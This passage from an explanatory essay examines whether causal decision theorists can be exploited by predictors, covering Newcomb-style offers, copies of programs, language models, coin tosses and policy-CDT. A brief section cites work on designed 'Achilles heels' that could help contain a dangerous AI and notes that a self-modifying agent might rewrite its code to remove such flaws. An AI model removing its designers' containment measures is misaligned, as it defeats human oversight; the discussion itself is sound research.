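An argument from expected loss assumes that an agent's forecast of his own losses counts against the choice that leads to them. The two-stage schemes avoid that assumption, but they assume that a rational agent's choices at different times must be consistent. If the seller is infallible, a single choice is enough for a certain loss, but CDT then has to weigh outcomes that the buyer considers impossible. Bets on the past don't require a seller who can predict the agent's choice, but the agent has to be certain of determinism and still regard the choice as his own. The assumption about forecasts seems the easiest to accept, since a CDT buyer already relies on his forecast when he pays $0.20 on Monday.

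## Could anyone predict an agent well enough, and are computer programs easier targets?

Nearly all of these schemes need someone who can predict the agent's choice. A causal decision theorist could accept the arithmetic and reply that nobody can predict choices well enough to make money. Oesterheld and Conitzer agree that this would be the most convincing defence of CDT if it were true. That claim looks doubtful for people and is much harder to maintain for computer programs.

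### Predicting people

The seller in the adversarial offer only needs to predict with more than 50% accuracy to be able to choose a profitable prize. Rock-paper-scissors has the same structure, and most people fall into patterns that an opponent can exploit. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that predicts a player's next move from that player's earlier moves and other players' records. By October 2020, it had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost.

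Suppose someone with that record played for the stakes described earlier, collecting $6 for a win and paying $5 for a loss. For every 100 wins he would have 161 losses, so he would collect $600 and pay $805, and continuing to play would still be rational under CDT.

People might take more care with money at stake, and the program can watch the same person for many rounds, whereas a seller who meets a buyer once has less data. But Neal argues that a predictor could use ordinary statistics to predict even strangers well enough for Newcomb's problem. The predictor would sort people into categories, for example by whether they have studied philosophy, and find out what share of each category takes one box.

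In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a category in which 55% do. A predictor who goes with the majority in each category correctly predicts 73% of the one-boxers and 89% of the two-boxers. She can make these rates equal by predicting one-boxing for everyone in the second category and for a random 14% of the first. She then correctly predicts about 77% of both one-boxers and two-boxers, far above the 50.05% at which EDT starts to recommend one-boxing.

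The predictor would have to deceive people to collect her data, because what people say they would do is a poor guide to what they would do with a million dollars in front of them. She has to convince a first batch of people that she is already accurate, then watch them choose. If their choices don't allow her to reach the accuracy she claimed, she claims a lower figure to a new batch, and repeats this until she can predict as accurately as she claims. Neal thinks this would involve only ordinary difficulties.

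There is a little evidence that suitable patterns exist. In 1992 the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a program had predicted their choice in a Newcomb problem from their answers to earlier questions. The program did not exist, and 65% of the participants took one box. The experimenters later found a simple rule that would have correctly predicted 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal points out that these figures are probably too high, because the experimenters picked the rule using the same 40 people.

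A seller of boxes might not even need categories. Neal also describes an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, where the predictor makes the same prediction for everyone, based on which choice is more common. Suppose 70% of buyers offered two boxes take the one on the left. A seller who knows this can leave every left-hand box empty and put $3 in every right-hand one. If she charges $1 per box, then out of 100 buyers, 70 lose $1 each and 30 gain $2 each, so she makes $10.

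This works only while buyers don't know which box is more popular, since anyone who knew would buy the other one. The seller therefore has to keep her sales records private, or have an outsider keep them and fill the boxes. A buyer can know that one box is more popular, as long as his own leaning is his only evidence about which one it is. Newcomb's problem has the same limitation when the predictor relies on categories. A participant who knows her own category, and how often the predictor expects one-boxing from it, already knows how likely the million is. Her choice then gives her no further evidence, so EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes.

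### Can someone predict a buyer who can't settle?

A CDT agent in Newcomb's problem has no reason to waver, so it is easier to predict. Neal argues that this does not hold in Newcomb Insurance, where the agent chooses boxes and then bets on the predictor.

An agent could use CDT to choose a plan for both steps at once, trusting itself to carry the plan out. Comparing the plans leaves two, and both include a bet that the predictor was wrong. With that bet and Ahmed's original payoffs, taking one box pays $75 whatever she predicted, while taking both pays $175 if she predicted one box and loses $25 if she predicted both. The predictor has probably predicted whichever choice the agent expects to make, so the other choice looks better.

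Neal imagines a display that shows "1" or "2" and a button that switches between them. A bell rings when about ten minutes remain, and the number displayed when time runs out is the agent's choice. The agent keeps pressing the button as its beliefs shift, so the display shows each number about half the time. The final number depends on things like a stray thought about dinner or an uncomfortable chair.

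The agent wavers around the point where it thinks each prediction equally likely, and a predictor who knows only the agent's category can't foresee what it will finally choose. If that choice has no connection with the prediction, the predictor is right half the time. The case requires 75% accuracy, which Neal concludes no ordinary method could achieve. Even 80% accuracy would require a detailed simulation of the whole person.

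The argument depends on the agent choosing whole plans. An agent that works backwards from the bet knows it will bet on the predictor, and its first leaning towards one box or both reinforces itself. The agent's category might well predict that leaning. Neal accepts that this reasoning appears stable but doubts that first impressions should determine the choice.

The adversarial offer involves a single choice, so working backwards can't stop the buyer wavering. Neal suggests that his argument might rule out this case too, but leaves the question open. He would need a stronger result than for Newcomb Insurance, because the seller only has to be right a little over 50% of the time. A buyer who keeps switching between the boxes might spend slightly longer on the left one, or get tired and fall back on habit. The rock-paper-scissors record suggests that people usually leave some pattern even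 when it puts them at a disadvantage, so wavering would probably reduce the seller's profits without removing them.

### Running a copy of the buyer

People have thoughts that nobody else can inspect, which makes them harder to predict. Oesterheld and Conitzer ask us to imagine instead that the buyer is a deterministic computer program and that the seller has its source code. She can run a copy of the program on the same description of the offer and see what it buys.

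More sophisticated reasoning won't help the program, because the seller's copy reasons the same way. Suppose the program works out that the seller expects it to buy B1, and so switches to B2. The copy also switches to B2, so the seller leaves B2 empty. If the program then switches back, so does the copy. Two runs of a deterministic program can differ only if their inputs differ, so the seller has to reproduce everything the program will read, including the time on its clock. If she does, her predictions will always be right, and the program will lose its dollar whenever it buys a box.

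With a $3 prize, a seller who guessed would lose an average of $0.50 per sale, while one who ran a perfect copy of the buyer's program would gain $1. She would therefore pay up to $1 to run the copy. The buyer's program could try to interfere by running the seller's program to find out what she predicted. Each program would then run the other, and neither would finish. To avoid this, the seller can set a time limit and make no offer to a program that exceeds it.

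A defender of CDT might reply that a program this predictable isn't following CDT, because following the theory includes being unpredictable to the seller, either by out-thinking her or by acting randomly enough. Oesterheld and Conitzer find this reply unsatisfactory because it implies that no deterministic program could follow CDT if the seller knew its code.

The reply also makes following CDT depend on things outside the agent. If someone leaked the program's code on Monday night, the program would stop following CDT on Tuesday, even if its calculations and choice were the same as they would have been without the leak. As philosophers usually state the theory, an agent follows CDT if it chooses an option with the highest causal expected utility according to its own beliefs. A program can do that by working out a value for each box and picking the box with the higher value, or B1 if they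 tie. A defender may add a requirement that the agent be unpredictable, but this gives no guidance to a program that can't meet it.

Oesterheld and Conitzer add that the same method could in principle work on any physical agent that chooses deterministically, because someone could build an atom-by-atom copy. Neal is less confident about humans. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy, and for some people a tiny error in measuring the brain could change the choice. Neither problem arises for a program on an ordinary digital computer, because such computers are designed so that their contents can be copied exactly.

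### What if the buyer might be the copy?

Running a copy of the buyer may also change what CDT recommends. The copy has the same inputs, so if a program can have beliefs about its own situation, neither can tell whether it is the buyer or the copy.

Neal works this out for people in Newcomb's problem. He thinks that near-perfect prediction would require simulating a participant's thoughts in detail, and that the simulation would be conscious if consciousness depends only on how a system functions. A participant should then be 50% confident of being the simulation. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put the million in the real box. If she is the real participant, taking one box costs her $1,000. CDT therefore favours one-boxing by

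0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

This assumes that the simulated participant cares how much money the real one gets. If she didn't, the participant should decide as if she were certainly real, and CDT would recommend taking both boxes as usual. Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre in someone who can't rule out being the real participant.

The argument doesn't require a highly accurate predictor. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a predictor who is right 75% of the time. She tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she decides at random whether to fill the box. If it lands tails, she simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation one-boxes. Philosophers disagree about what probability the agent should give to being the simulation, for the same reasons that they disagree about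 Sleeping Beauty. One answer is 1/4, because the coin is fair and half of the agents in a tails world are simulations. The other is 1/3, because the agent is equally likely to be real after heads, real after tails, or simulated after tails. CDT favours one-boxing by $249,250 on the first answer and by about $332,667 on the second. With these payoffs, it favours one-boxing whenever the probability of being the simulation is above 0.1%.

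Cooper and colleagues then prove a more general result for agents that give the second kind of answer. For these agents, the best policy to commit to in advance is always *ratifiable*, meaning that it still has the highest causal expected utility once the agent is sure of following it. The proof assumes that a small change in the agent's policy never produces a sudden jump in the predictor's behaviour, and that separate instances of the agent can randomise independently of each other.

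A causal decision theorist might hope that this also gets CDT to decline the adversarial offer. Suppose the seller runs one copy of the buyer and uses its choice as her prediction. The buyer thinks it is 50% likely to be the copy, and cares about the real buyer's money either way. CDT then values its options like this:

| What the buyer expects its other instance to do | Buy B1 | Buy B2 | Buy neither |
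|---|---|---|---|
| Buy B1 | −$1.00 | $2.00 | $1.00 |
| Buy B2 | $2.00 | −$1.00 | $1.00 |
| Buy one box, with equal chances of either | $0.50 | $0.50 | $1.00 |
| Buy neither | $1.00 | $1.00 | $0 |

In the third row, declining is best. If the buyer is the copy, declining causes the seller to fill both boxes, and the real buyer gains $2. If it is the real buyer, it gains nothing by declining, so the average gain is $1. CDT never recommends declining when the buyer is sure of being real.

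But the recommendation doesn't last. Once the buyer is sure it will decline, it expects its other instance to decline as well, and buying then looks better, as the last row shows. It can't settle on B1 or B2 either, because expecting to choose one makes the other look better. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each of the three options a third of the time, which gains an average of $0.67 if the copy and the buyer randomise independently. A deterministic program can't do this, because its copy always makes the same choice. Cooper and colleagues warn that their version of CDT works badly for agents that can't randomise. So uncertainty about being the copy gives CDT a good reason to take one box in Newcomb's problem but no lasting reason to refuse the adversarial offer.

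The general result is also weaker than it may sound, because bad policies can be ratifiable too. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, a variation on the Prisoner's Dilemma between twins, an agent can settle on never cooperating, on cooperating 36% of the time, or on cooperating 88% of the time. The 88% policy is the best available and the 36% policy is the worst.

### Selling to several similar agents

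A contributor to the AI researchers' forum discussions has suggested that a human bookmaker could make money without a predictor, by dealing with several very similar CDT agents and exploiting their inability to coordinate.

The adversarial offer is easy to adapt. Suppose the bookmaker puts two similar agents in separate rooms and offers each of them the same two tickets for $1 each. Each agent may buy one ticket or neither, and a ticket pays $3 if the other agent hasn't bought the same one. The other agent can't buy both, so by the same proof as before, at least one ticket has an expected profit of at least $0.50 under CDT.

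If the agents pick the same ticket three times out of four, the bookmaker takes in $2 from every pair and pays out $6 only the quarter of the time that they pick different ones, for an average gain of $0.50 per pair. The agents could each have made $2 by choosing different tickets, but they can't communicate, and any reason one finds for taking the first ticket is likely to occur to the other too.

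The bookmaker needs to know how often the agents' choices match, but nothing about what either will choose. Both agents are real and buying for themselves, so neither has to wonder whether it is a simulation. Copying a program produces a near-identical pair of buyers, which is seldom found among humans.

### Present AI systems

Anyone who runs a language model can copy it, reset it after each answer and make it the same offer a thousand times. Such models usually choose their words using random numbers. A seller who has the model and the starting value (or "seed") for those numbers can often reproduce its answer exactly. Without the seed, she can still learn how often the model picks each box. A hundred trials would usually be enough to show that a model buys B1 60% of the time and B2 40%. She could then leave B1 empty, put $2.25 in B2 and make an average of $0.10 per sale.

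As with human buyers, this fails if the model has access to its own record, because it can then buy B2 every time. If it picks the boxes equally often and the seller doesn't have the random seed, the trials don't help her predict its choice.

Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, suggested that this sort of weakness could survive in very capable systems. An "Achilles heel" here is a lasting flaw that designers could put into a system, which would do little harm in ordinary situations but cause obviously bad decisions in rare ones. CDT is one candidate. Casper's example is a repeated game, much like Armstrong's "zero", "one" or "leave", against a predictor who has the agent's source code. Casper thinks some of these flaws could help people contain a dangerous system.

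A program that runs CDT might not keep running it. Casper notes that a CDT agent would choose to rewrite its own code because of Newcomb's problem, just as it would pay to commit to one-boxing before the predictor examined it. A CDT agent that expects a seller to examine its code next week would also choose to rewrite it. An agent that can change itself might therefore remove the flaw before anyone exploited it, at least for predictions that nobody has made yet.

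Today's systems also learn much of their behaviour, and nobody programs them to calculate causal expected utilities. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied simple value-based learners in settings where the rewards can depend on the learner's policy. A value-based learner estimates how much reward each action brings and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues prove that such a learner can't settle on a policy that isn't ratifiable. A ratifiable policy always exists in their setting, but in some cases the learner normally can't reach it and so never settles.

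In this respect the learner resembles a CDT agent, and it can't settle on declining the adversarial offer. If it did, the seller would fill both boxes, and the learner would gain $2 the next time it bought one as an experiment.

But a learner that never settles needn't keep losing money. Suppose that, apart from occasional experiments, it buys a box only when its average winnings from that box so far are above zero. A loss costs $1, so its total from either box can't fall more than $1 below zero unless the seller foresees the experiments too. Armstrong's player would never stop paying a perfect predictor. Learning from results could therefore protect a system that would lose money if it calculated what CDT recommends.

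Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning*, test learners in environments that simulate the agent and respond to what it would have done. They argue that an agent needs to reflect on itself to do well across many such environments, and they released a software library for measuring this self-reflection. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) argues that CDT and EDT agents both misrepresent how the environment works in Newcomb's problem.

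For language models, the evidence comes mostly from their answers to questions about such problems. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions on Newcomb-like cases. Some ask for an attitude, such as whether to cooperate with an exact copy in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and others test whether the model can follow the reasoning. The study measures how similar two models are by how often they give the same answer. Two models that answered at random would agree about 34% of the time. A bookmaker with two similar agents would want to know how often they choose the same ticket.

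The study also reports that telling models how similar they are to each other can lead them to cooperate. CDT gives no weight to similarity in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, so a model that cooperates there because its partner resembles it is not following CDT. Such a model might also reject the adversarial offer, though its answers about one problem only roughly predict what it would do in another. A seller could find out by first making the offer to a copy of the model.

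## Does tossing a coin or insisting on a stable choice protect a causal decision theorist?

A computer program can use random numbers to become hard to predict, and a person could toss a coin for the same purpose. In the adversarial offer, the buyer cannot randomize, and some defenders of CDT object to that restriction. Others object that the buyer acts too early, on a valuation that his own choice will overturn. They think CDT would serve him better if he deliberated for longer or insisted on a choice he would still endorse after making it.

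### None of the three choices is ratifiable

Taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is ratifiable, because it still looks best once the agent is sure of doing it. None of the options in the adversarial offer is. If the seller is 75% accurate and her mistakes are evenly split, CDT values the options like this:

| If the buyer is sure he will | B1 is worth | B2 is worth | Declining is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
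| buy B1 | −$0.25 | $1.63 | $0 |
| buy B2 | $1.63 | −$0.25 | $0 |
| decline | $1.63 | $1.63 | $0 |

A buyer who is sure they will buy one box would rather buy the other, and a buyer who is sure they will decline would rather buy either box.

Some philosophers, including William Harper and Paul Weirich, have held that a rational agent may choose only ratifiable options. This rule would rule out buying either box, but it would also rule out declining. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that the buyer could satisfy it only by choosing each box half the time, using randomness that the seller cannot predict.

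### What happens if the buyer keeps deliberating

The philosopher Brian Skyrms worked out a model of how an agent might keep deliberating in cases like this, and Arntzenius, Joyce and Armendt all draw on it. Applied to the offer, it has four steps:

1. The buyer works out the CDT value of each option from his current beliefs.
2. He raises his probability of choosing any option that is better than average, and lowers it for any that is worse. (The average gives more weight to the options he is more likely to choose.)
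3. He revises his beliefs about the seller's prediction to match.
4. He repeats this until nothing changes.

The model doesn't fix how far the buyer shifts his probabilities each time. *Regret and instability in causal decision theory* (Joyce 2012) gives the example of a simple rule that multiplies each option's probability by its value and divides by the average value. The rule only works if the worst outcome counts as zero, so we first add $1 to every value. Suppose the buyer starts out 60% likely to decline, 30% likely to buy B1 and 10% likely to buy B2.

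| Round | Chance he buys B1 | Chance he buys B2 | Chance he declines | Value of B1 | Value of B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 10% | 60% | $1.06 | $1.44 |
| 1 | 42% | 17% | 41% | $0.83 | $1.31 |
| 2 | 49% | 25% | 26% | $0.70 | $1.16 |
| 5 | 50% | 44% | 6% | $0.68 | $0.80 |
| 10 | 50% | 50% | under 1% | $0.69 | $0.69 |

He ends up evenly split between the boxes, with no chance of declining. Other starting points and other rules of this kind give the same result, as long as he starts with some chance of buying each box and doesn't shift his probabilities too abruptly. Deliberation can only stop when all the options he might still choose are equally good. Declining is always worth $0 and at least one box is always worth at least $0.50, so declining can't be one of those options. Solomon finds the same thing in the Frustrater, where the agent's probability of taking the safe envelope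 falls to zero.

So longer deliberation doesn't help this buyer, who began with better than even odds of keeping his dollar and lost those odds by deliberating.

The buyer still has to pick a box. Armendt advises people who see their deliberation heading for a tie to "just pick". The buyer might take the box on the left, or the one he looked at last. The seller's 75% accuracy applies to the box he ends up buying, however he chooses it, so if she is that accurate, he still loses $0.25 on average.

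Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, doubts that anyone could be that accurate. A predictor can simulate the agent's reasoning up to the tie, but the agent has no reason for breaking it one way or the other, so there is no further reasoning to simulate. However, people can have habits without having reasons for them, and a copy of a deterministic program will break a tie just as the original does.

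The buyer also can't stay at the resting point if he knows how he will break the tie. If he realised that he always takes the first box in a tie, he would become sure of buying B1 and would then prefer B2.

### What CDT requires the buyer to believe and to do

Joyce rejects the rule that an agent may choose only ratifiable options. On this view, CDT requires the agent's beliefs to have settled before he acts, but it doesn't require him to choose something he will still prefer afterwards.

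Joyce compares an agent who acts on his first valuation to a blackjack player who asks for another card without looking at her face-down card. She loses nothing by looking, and what she sees might change her mind. Similarly, the buyer loses nothing by noticing which box he is leaning towards, which tells him something about the seller's prediction. Once he has taken all such information into account, he may choose any option that is tied for best.

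Joyce's main example is a version of Andy Egan's Murder Lesion. You are deciding whether to shoot a despot. Killing him is worth 10 units, shooting and missing is worth −30, and holding fire is worth 0. One person in five has a brain lesion that makes people much more likely to shoot but also makes them miss. At first, shooting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. But finding that you favour shooting is evidence that you have the lesion. Your deliberation settles when you are 25% confident that you have it, and shooting is then worth 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 30 = 0. You may then either shoot or hold fire, although you will regret whichever you choose.

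Joyce ignores the regret because the agent's valuation already includes it. We can check this for the adversarial offer. At the resting point, the buyer thinks he is equally likely to buy B1 or B2. B1 is worth −$0.25 if he buys B1 and $1.63 if he buys B2. The average is $0.69, which is the value CDT assigns to B1.

The problem with relying on the $1.63 figure is that it is what B1 would be worth if the buyer were going to buy B2, so he will never collect it by buying B1. Joyce would answer that the buyer can't yet rule out buying either box and must judge both from the same state of belief. The evidentialist thinks he should judge each box on the assumption that he buys it.

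The offer is also a harder case for Joyce than Murder Lesion. Holding fire is still one of the tied options when deliberation ends in Murder Lesion, so a cautious person may choose it, but deliberation eliminates the cautious option in the adversarial offer.

Some who use Skyrms's model disagree with Joyce about when an agent may act. Armendt thinks that someone tired or short of time may stop early and take whatever is best at that moment. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, accepts that real deliberation always takes time and effort, but thinks we can ignore this when comparing the best versions of the two theories. The disagreement makes little difference to the buyer, since in every round some box has a higher expected utility than declining.

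Arntzenius goes further than Joyce and requires a rational agent to be at the resting point whenever he chooses. He treats an agent who is 50% likely to do each of two things as performing a "mixed" act, much as if he had tossed a coin. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that in many such cases this proposal relies on an incorrect way of calculating expected utility, and tentatively defends Joyce's alternative. Even if the proposal is right, a buyer evenly split between two boxes is unpredictable only if the seller can't foresee what finally makes him choose one.

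### Giving the buyer a coin

Suppose the buyer does have a coin that the seller can't predict. She expects him to buy one of the boxes, so she leaves one empty and puts $3 in the other. If he lets the coin choose, he finds the money half the time and gains an average of

0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

This is why Schwarz expects a buyer who stays undecided to make a profit. The buyer's indecision works like the coin, provided that the seller can't predict how it will end. The buyer then has no reason to pay to avoid the sale, and does better than an EDT buyer who declines.

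That comparison is a little unfair to EDT, because an EDT buyer who has the coin will also value tossing it at $0.50 and prefer that to declining. The CDT buyer does better only if he can randomise and the EDT buyer can't.

Schwarz's reply also changes the case. In the original offer, both parties believe the seller predicts the buyer's choice with 75% accuracy, whichever box he chooses. If she couldn't predict how his indecision would end, she would be right only half the time. A buyer with good evidence for the 75% figure therefore has good evidence that his indecision is predictable. Then staying undecided is worth −$0.25, while CDT values naming either box at $0.69, so the indecision isn't stable either.

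### How the seller can respond

Even when the buyer has a real coin, CDT never requires him to toss it. Tossing is worth the average of the two boxes, so it can't be worth more than the better one. If B1 is worth $0.90 and B2 is worth $0.50, tossing is worth $0.70 and CDT recommends B1. If the boxes are worth the same, CDT permits tossing, but it also permits taking B1. A buyer who always takes B1 in a tie is following CDT, and the seller can exploit him.

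The seller can also break the tie herself. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest always putting an extra cent in B1. A buyer who thinks she is equally likely to have predicted either box then strictly prefers B1, and she can foresee this. But the extra cent makes little difference to a buyer who keeps deliberating. As he leans towards B1, that box looks worse to him, and he settles at about a 50.3% chance of buying it, where the two boxes are tied again.

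The seller could respond to buyers who toss a coin when indifferent by leaving both boxes empty whenever she predicts a toss. She may be unable to predict how the coin will land, but she can predict the decision to toss it as well as any other decision. No option is ratifiable in this version either, because a buyer who is sure he will toss expects both boxes to be empty and would rather decline.

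In this version, though, CDT may not recommend buying. The proof that it does relied on the buyer knowing that at least one box holds money, and he no longer knows this. Suppose he thinks there is a 40% chance that the seller predicted a toss and a 30% chance that she predicted each box. Each box then has only a 30% chance of holding $3, so buying it has an expected value of −$0.10, and CDT recommends declining.

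So Oesterheld and Conitzer propose that the seller watch for the toss instead of predicting it. She fills the boxes as before, according to which box she thinks he will end up with. If she then sees him take out a coin, she empties both. In a more futuristic version, she detects from his brain activity that he is reciting "eeny, meeny, miny, moe". Tossing now causes the boxes to be empty, so its expected value under CDT is about −$1, and the buyer won't do it. The other three options are the same as in the original offer, so CDT recommends buying a box.

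In their last suggestion, the seller doesn't need to observe the buyer. She again leaves the boxes empty if she predicts a toss, but she raises the prize to make up for his suspicion that they are empty. Suppose he thinks there is a 50% chance that she predicted a toss and a 25% chance that she predicted each box. With a $5 prize, each box is worth 0.25 × $5 − $1 = $0.25 to him, so CDT recommends buying. If she is 90% accurate whatever he does, she pays out on at most one sale in ten and makes at least $0.50 per sale on average.

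Unlike the others, this suggestion requires the seller to know how likely the buyer thinks it is that the boxes are empty, and it fails if the buyer is already certain that he will toss. In that case, he and the seller agree about how likely the boxes are to hold money, so any prize large enough to tempt him would lose her money. Watching for the toss is simpler and works whatever the buyer believes, unless he can randomise without her noticing.

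### Is it unfair to penalise a coin toss?

One can object that penalties like these could make any theory look bad. Lu imagines a demon who punishes people for deliberating as causal decision theorists, and says that such punishment could hardly refute CDT. A seller who punishes coin-tossers may seem much the same.

The seller's penalty differs from the punishment by Lu's demon because tossing a coin is something the buyer does and not just a way of thinking. Anyone who tosses one pays the same penalty, whatever theory he follows. An EDT buyer who knows about the penalty declines the offer and gives up only the chance of a profit. A CDT buyer could also avoid the penalty and keep his dollar by declining, whereas a causal decision theorist can avoid the demon's punishment only by ceasing to be one.

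Penalties for randomising have also long been part of the subject. Armendt mentions Weirich's version of Death in Damascus, in which Death interrupts his appointments to hunt down anyone who chooses a city at random. Armendt thinks such rules impose a constraint from outside the problem, but he also warns against "solving" a problem by giving the agent extra options.

The complaint is stronger when the seller has to know that the buyer will randomise, rather than what he will choose. But she can make random buying unprofitable by looking only at choices. Suppose the buyer is a computer program that uses random numbers, and she runs it on the offer twice, with different numbers. If both runs buy the same box, she leaves that box empty and fills the other. If both decline, she fills both boxes. If the runs differ, she leaves both boxes empty.

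A program that buys each box half the time will choose different boxes in the two runs half the time. When the runs agree, only one box holds money, and the program has an even chance of picking it. It therefore finds $3 in a quarter of its purchases and loses an average of $0.25 per purchase, as the original buyer did.

A ratifiable policy here is to decline about 53% of the time and buy each box about 24% of the time. Buying a box and declining are then both worth $0, so the program breaks even on average, as it would by declining every time.

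### If no choice is stable, does CDT forbid anything?

When the seller can foresee how the buyer's indecision will end, Schwarz accepts that there is no stable choice and no stable state of indecision. He sees no appeal in the idea that buying a box is right, and finds it intuitive that declining is better. But he also has some sympathy for the view that in this case no option is either rationally permitted or rationally forbidden.

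This would mean that CDT does not recommend a bad purchase. Schwarz thinks it also means that CDT does not recommend the certain loss in the two-stage version, because CDT never endorsed the purchase that the buyer pays to avoid.

Requiring a stable choice does not protect the buyer, who still has to do something when he meets the seller. If CDT forbids nothing, he does nothing wrong by its standards when he buys a box, even though he loses $0.25 on average and could have predicted the loss. If declining is better, as Schwarz finds intuitive, something other than the stability requirement must explain why, because declining fails that requirement too.

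Joyce's view has the opposite difficulty. It permits the buyer to pick either box, but following that advice costs him money whenever the seller can foresee his pick. Defenders of either view could reply that the mistake is to suppose she can foresee it, but that objection rejects the scenario without showing how CDT can handle it.

### Dicing with Death

In the variants so far, tossing a coin would help the buyer unless the seller penalised it. In Dicing with Death, Ahmed's variation on Death in Damascus, a merchant offers the man a coin for a small fee. Death can't predict how the coin will land, so using it would halve the man's risk of dying, yet a causal decision theorist won't pay for it.

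Lu goes through Ahmed's proof of this. Let survival be worth 10 units and death 0, and let p be the man's probability that Death is in Damascus.

- Going to Aleppo is worth 10p.
- Staying in Damascus is worth 10 − 10p.
- Tossing the coin is worth 5 minus the fee, because he has an even chance of avoiding Death wherever Death is.

The first two values add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more. This means at least one city is always better than paying for the coin, however small the fee. After further deliberation, he is evenly split between the cities, as he was without the merchant, and has no chance of using the coin.

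Under EDT, by contrast, either choice of city is worth 0.1 if Death is 99% accurate, because the man has a 1% chance of surviving in whichever city he chooses for himself. EDT therefore recommends paying up to 4.9 units for the coin, almost half of what his life is worth to him.

Lu accepts the proof but denies that paying is the only rational option, partly because the man may not need the merchant. Harper suggested that an agent could reason himself into becoming a kind of chance device, which would let him randomise for free. The man could also toss the coin he was about to pay with. If either is possible, and Death can't foresee the result, CDT is right that he should refuse to pay. But Ahmed's case is about a man whose unaided choice Death can foresee. CDT would permit him to use a free coin that was just as good, but it would equally permit him to choose a city himself and almost certainly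 die.

Lu also thinks that our intuition in favour of paying comes from a different kind of case. Suppose you have to take a penalty kick against a goalkeeper who saves 99% of penalties. You have a gadget that will randomise the direction of your kick at the last moment, but using it will leave a small scar on your hand. If the goalkeeper works by watching your muscles and face as you run up, you should use the gadget. CDT also recommends using it, because it makes his method fail.

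Now suppose the goalkeeper decides which way to dive when you first walk onto the pitch, and then closes his eyes. Lu thinks using the gadget would be pointless, since it can't affect a decision the goalkeeper has already made, and Dicing with Death is like this second case.

The second case is convincing if we doubt, as most people probably would, that a goalkeeper with his eyes closed could save 99% of penalties. But if we accept the figure, kickers who choose a side themselves score once in a hundred attempts and those who use the gadget score about half the time, so getting a scar to use it seems reasonable. Lu grants that causal decision theorists will fare badly in Dicing with Death if Death's powers are real and the man can't randomise on his own, but blames the situation and not the theory.

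Solomon defends indifference to a free coin in another way. If the man goes to Aleppo, his objective chance of dying is either 0 or 1, depending on what Death predicted. Tossing the coin makes it 1/2, which lowers his risk if the chance would have been 1 and raises it if the chance would have been 0. At the resting point he thinks these two cases are equally likely, so he thinks the coin is as likely to raise his risk as to lower it.

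This is correct at the resting point, but the man can't choose a city and still think the two possibilities equally likely. Once he is sure he is going to Aleppo, he thinks his chance of dying there is about 99%. He knows this in advance, just as the buyer in the adversarial offer knows that the box he picks will probably be empty. *Cheating Death in Damascus* agrees with Ahmed and argues that CDT's account of what depends on an agent's choice is incomplete.

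CDT's advice also changes with the timing, as it did with the sale on Tuesday. Suppose the merchant comes on Monday, after Death has made his prediction, and offers to settle the man's choice of city by tossing the coin on Tuesday. The man expects that if he refuses and chooses for himself, he will almost certainly die, so on Monday he would pay up to 4.9 units for the coin. On Tuesday he would pay nothing for it.

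## Can causal decision theory be amended to refuse the offer and still take both boxes?

If neither flipping a coin nor deliberating longer protects the buyer, a causal decision theorist can try changing the theory. To succeed, the amended theory would have to recommend buying neither box on Tuesday and refusing to pay $0.20 on Monday, but still recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

### Keeping to an earlier plan

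The buyer pays on Monday to avoid what he will do on Tuesday. He would have no reason to pay if, on Tuesday, he did whatever he would have committed himself to on Monday. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this rule policy-CDT. An agent who follows it compares whole policies and later sticks to the one that came out best, even though he has no way of binding himself in advance.

In the opt-out version, he has four policies. He can pay the $0.20, or he can refuse and then buy B1, buy B2 or buy nothing. Refusing and buying nothing is $0.20 better than paying, whatever the seller predicted, so he never pays. But he prefers buying a box to buying nothing. The seller made her prediction on Sunday, so on Monday CDT gives the policy of buying B1 the same value that it gives to buying B1 on Tuesday, and the same goes for B2. At least one of those policies is worth $0.50 or more. He therefore refuses to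 pay, buys a box and loses $0.25 on average. He no longer loses money for certain, but his average loss is five cents more than the $0.20 he refused to pay. Policy-CDT changes nothing in the original offer, which involves only one choice.

Choosing a policy after the seller has made her prediction doesn't stop the bad purchase. The buyer would do better to follow the policy he would have chosen on Saturday, before the prediction. A commitment to buy B1 would then probably cause the seller to leave B1 empty, so CDT values it at −$0.25 and prefers a commitment to buy nothing. But the same rule recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, because CDT favours committing to one box if the predictor has yet to examine the agent.

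One could instead start from the agent's first decision, but Oesterheld and Conitzer show that this makes the advice depend on trivial details. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint. On Friday a predictor scans his brain, and on Saturday he faces Newcomb's problem. Under this proposal, he should take one box because his first decision came before the scan, but he should take both if nobody offered him the peppermint.

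Oesterheld and Conitzer also imagine that the buyer's wife makes Monday's decision. The couple share a bank account, beliefs and a decision theory. If both follow ordinary CDT, she pays the $0.20. Oesterheld and Conitzer don't know what policy-CDT should recommend here. If a policy covers only one person's choices, the husband will buy a box on Tuesday, and his wife is right to pay to prevent it. If it covers both of them, the theory needs a rule for when two people count as one agent.

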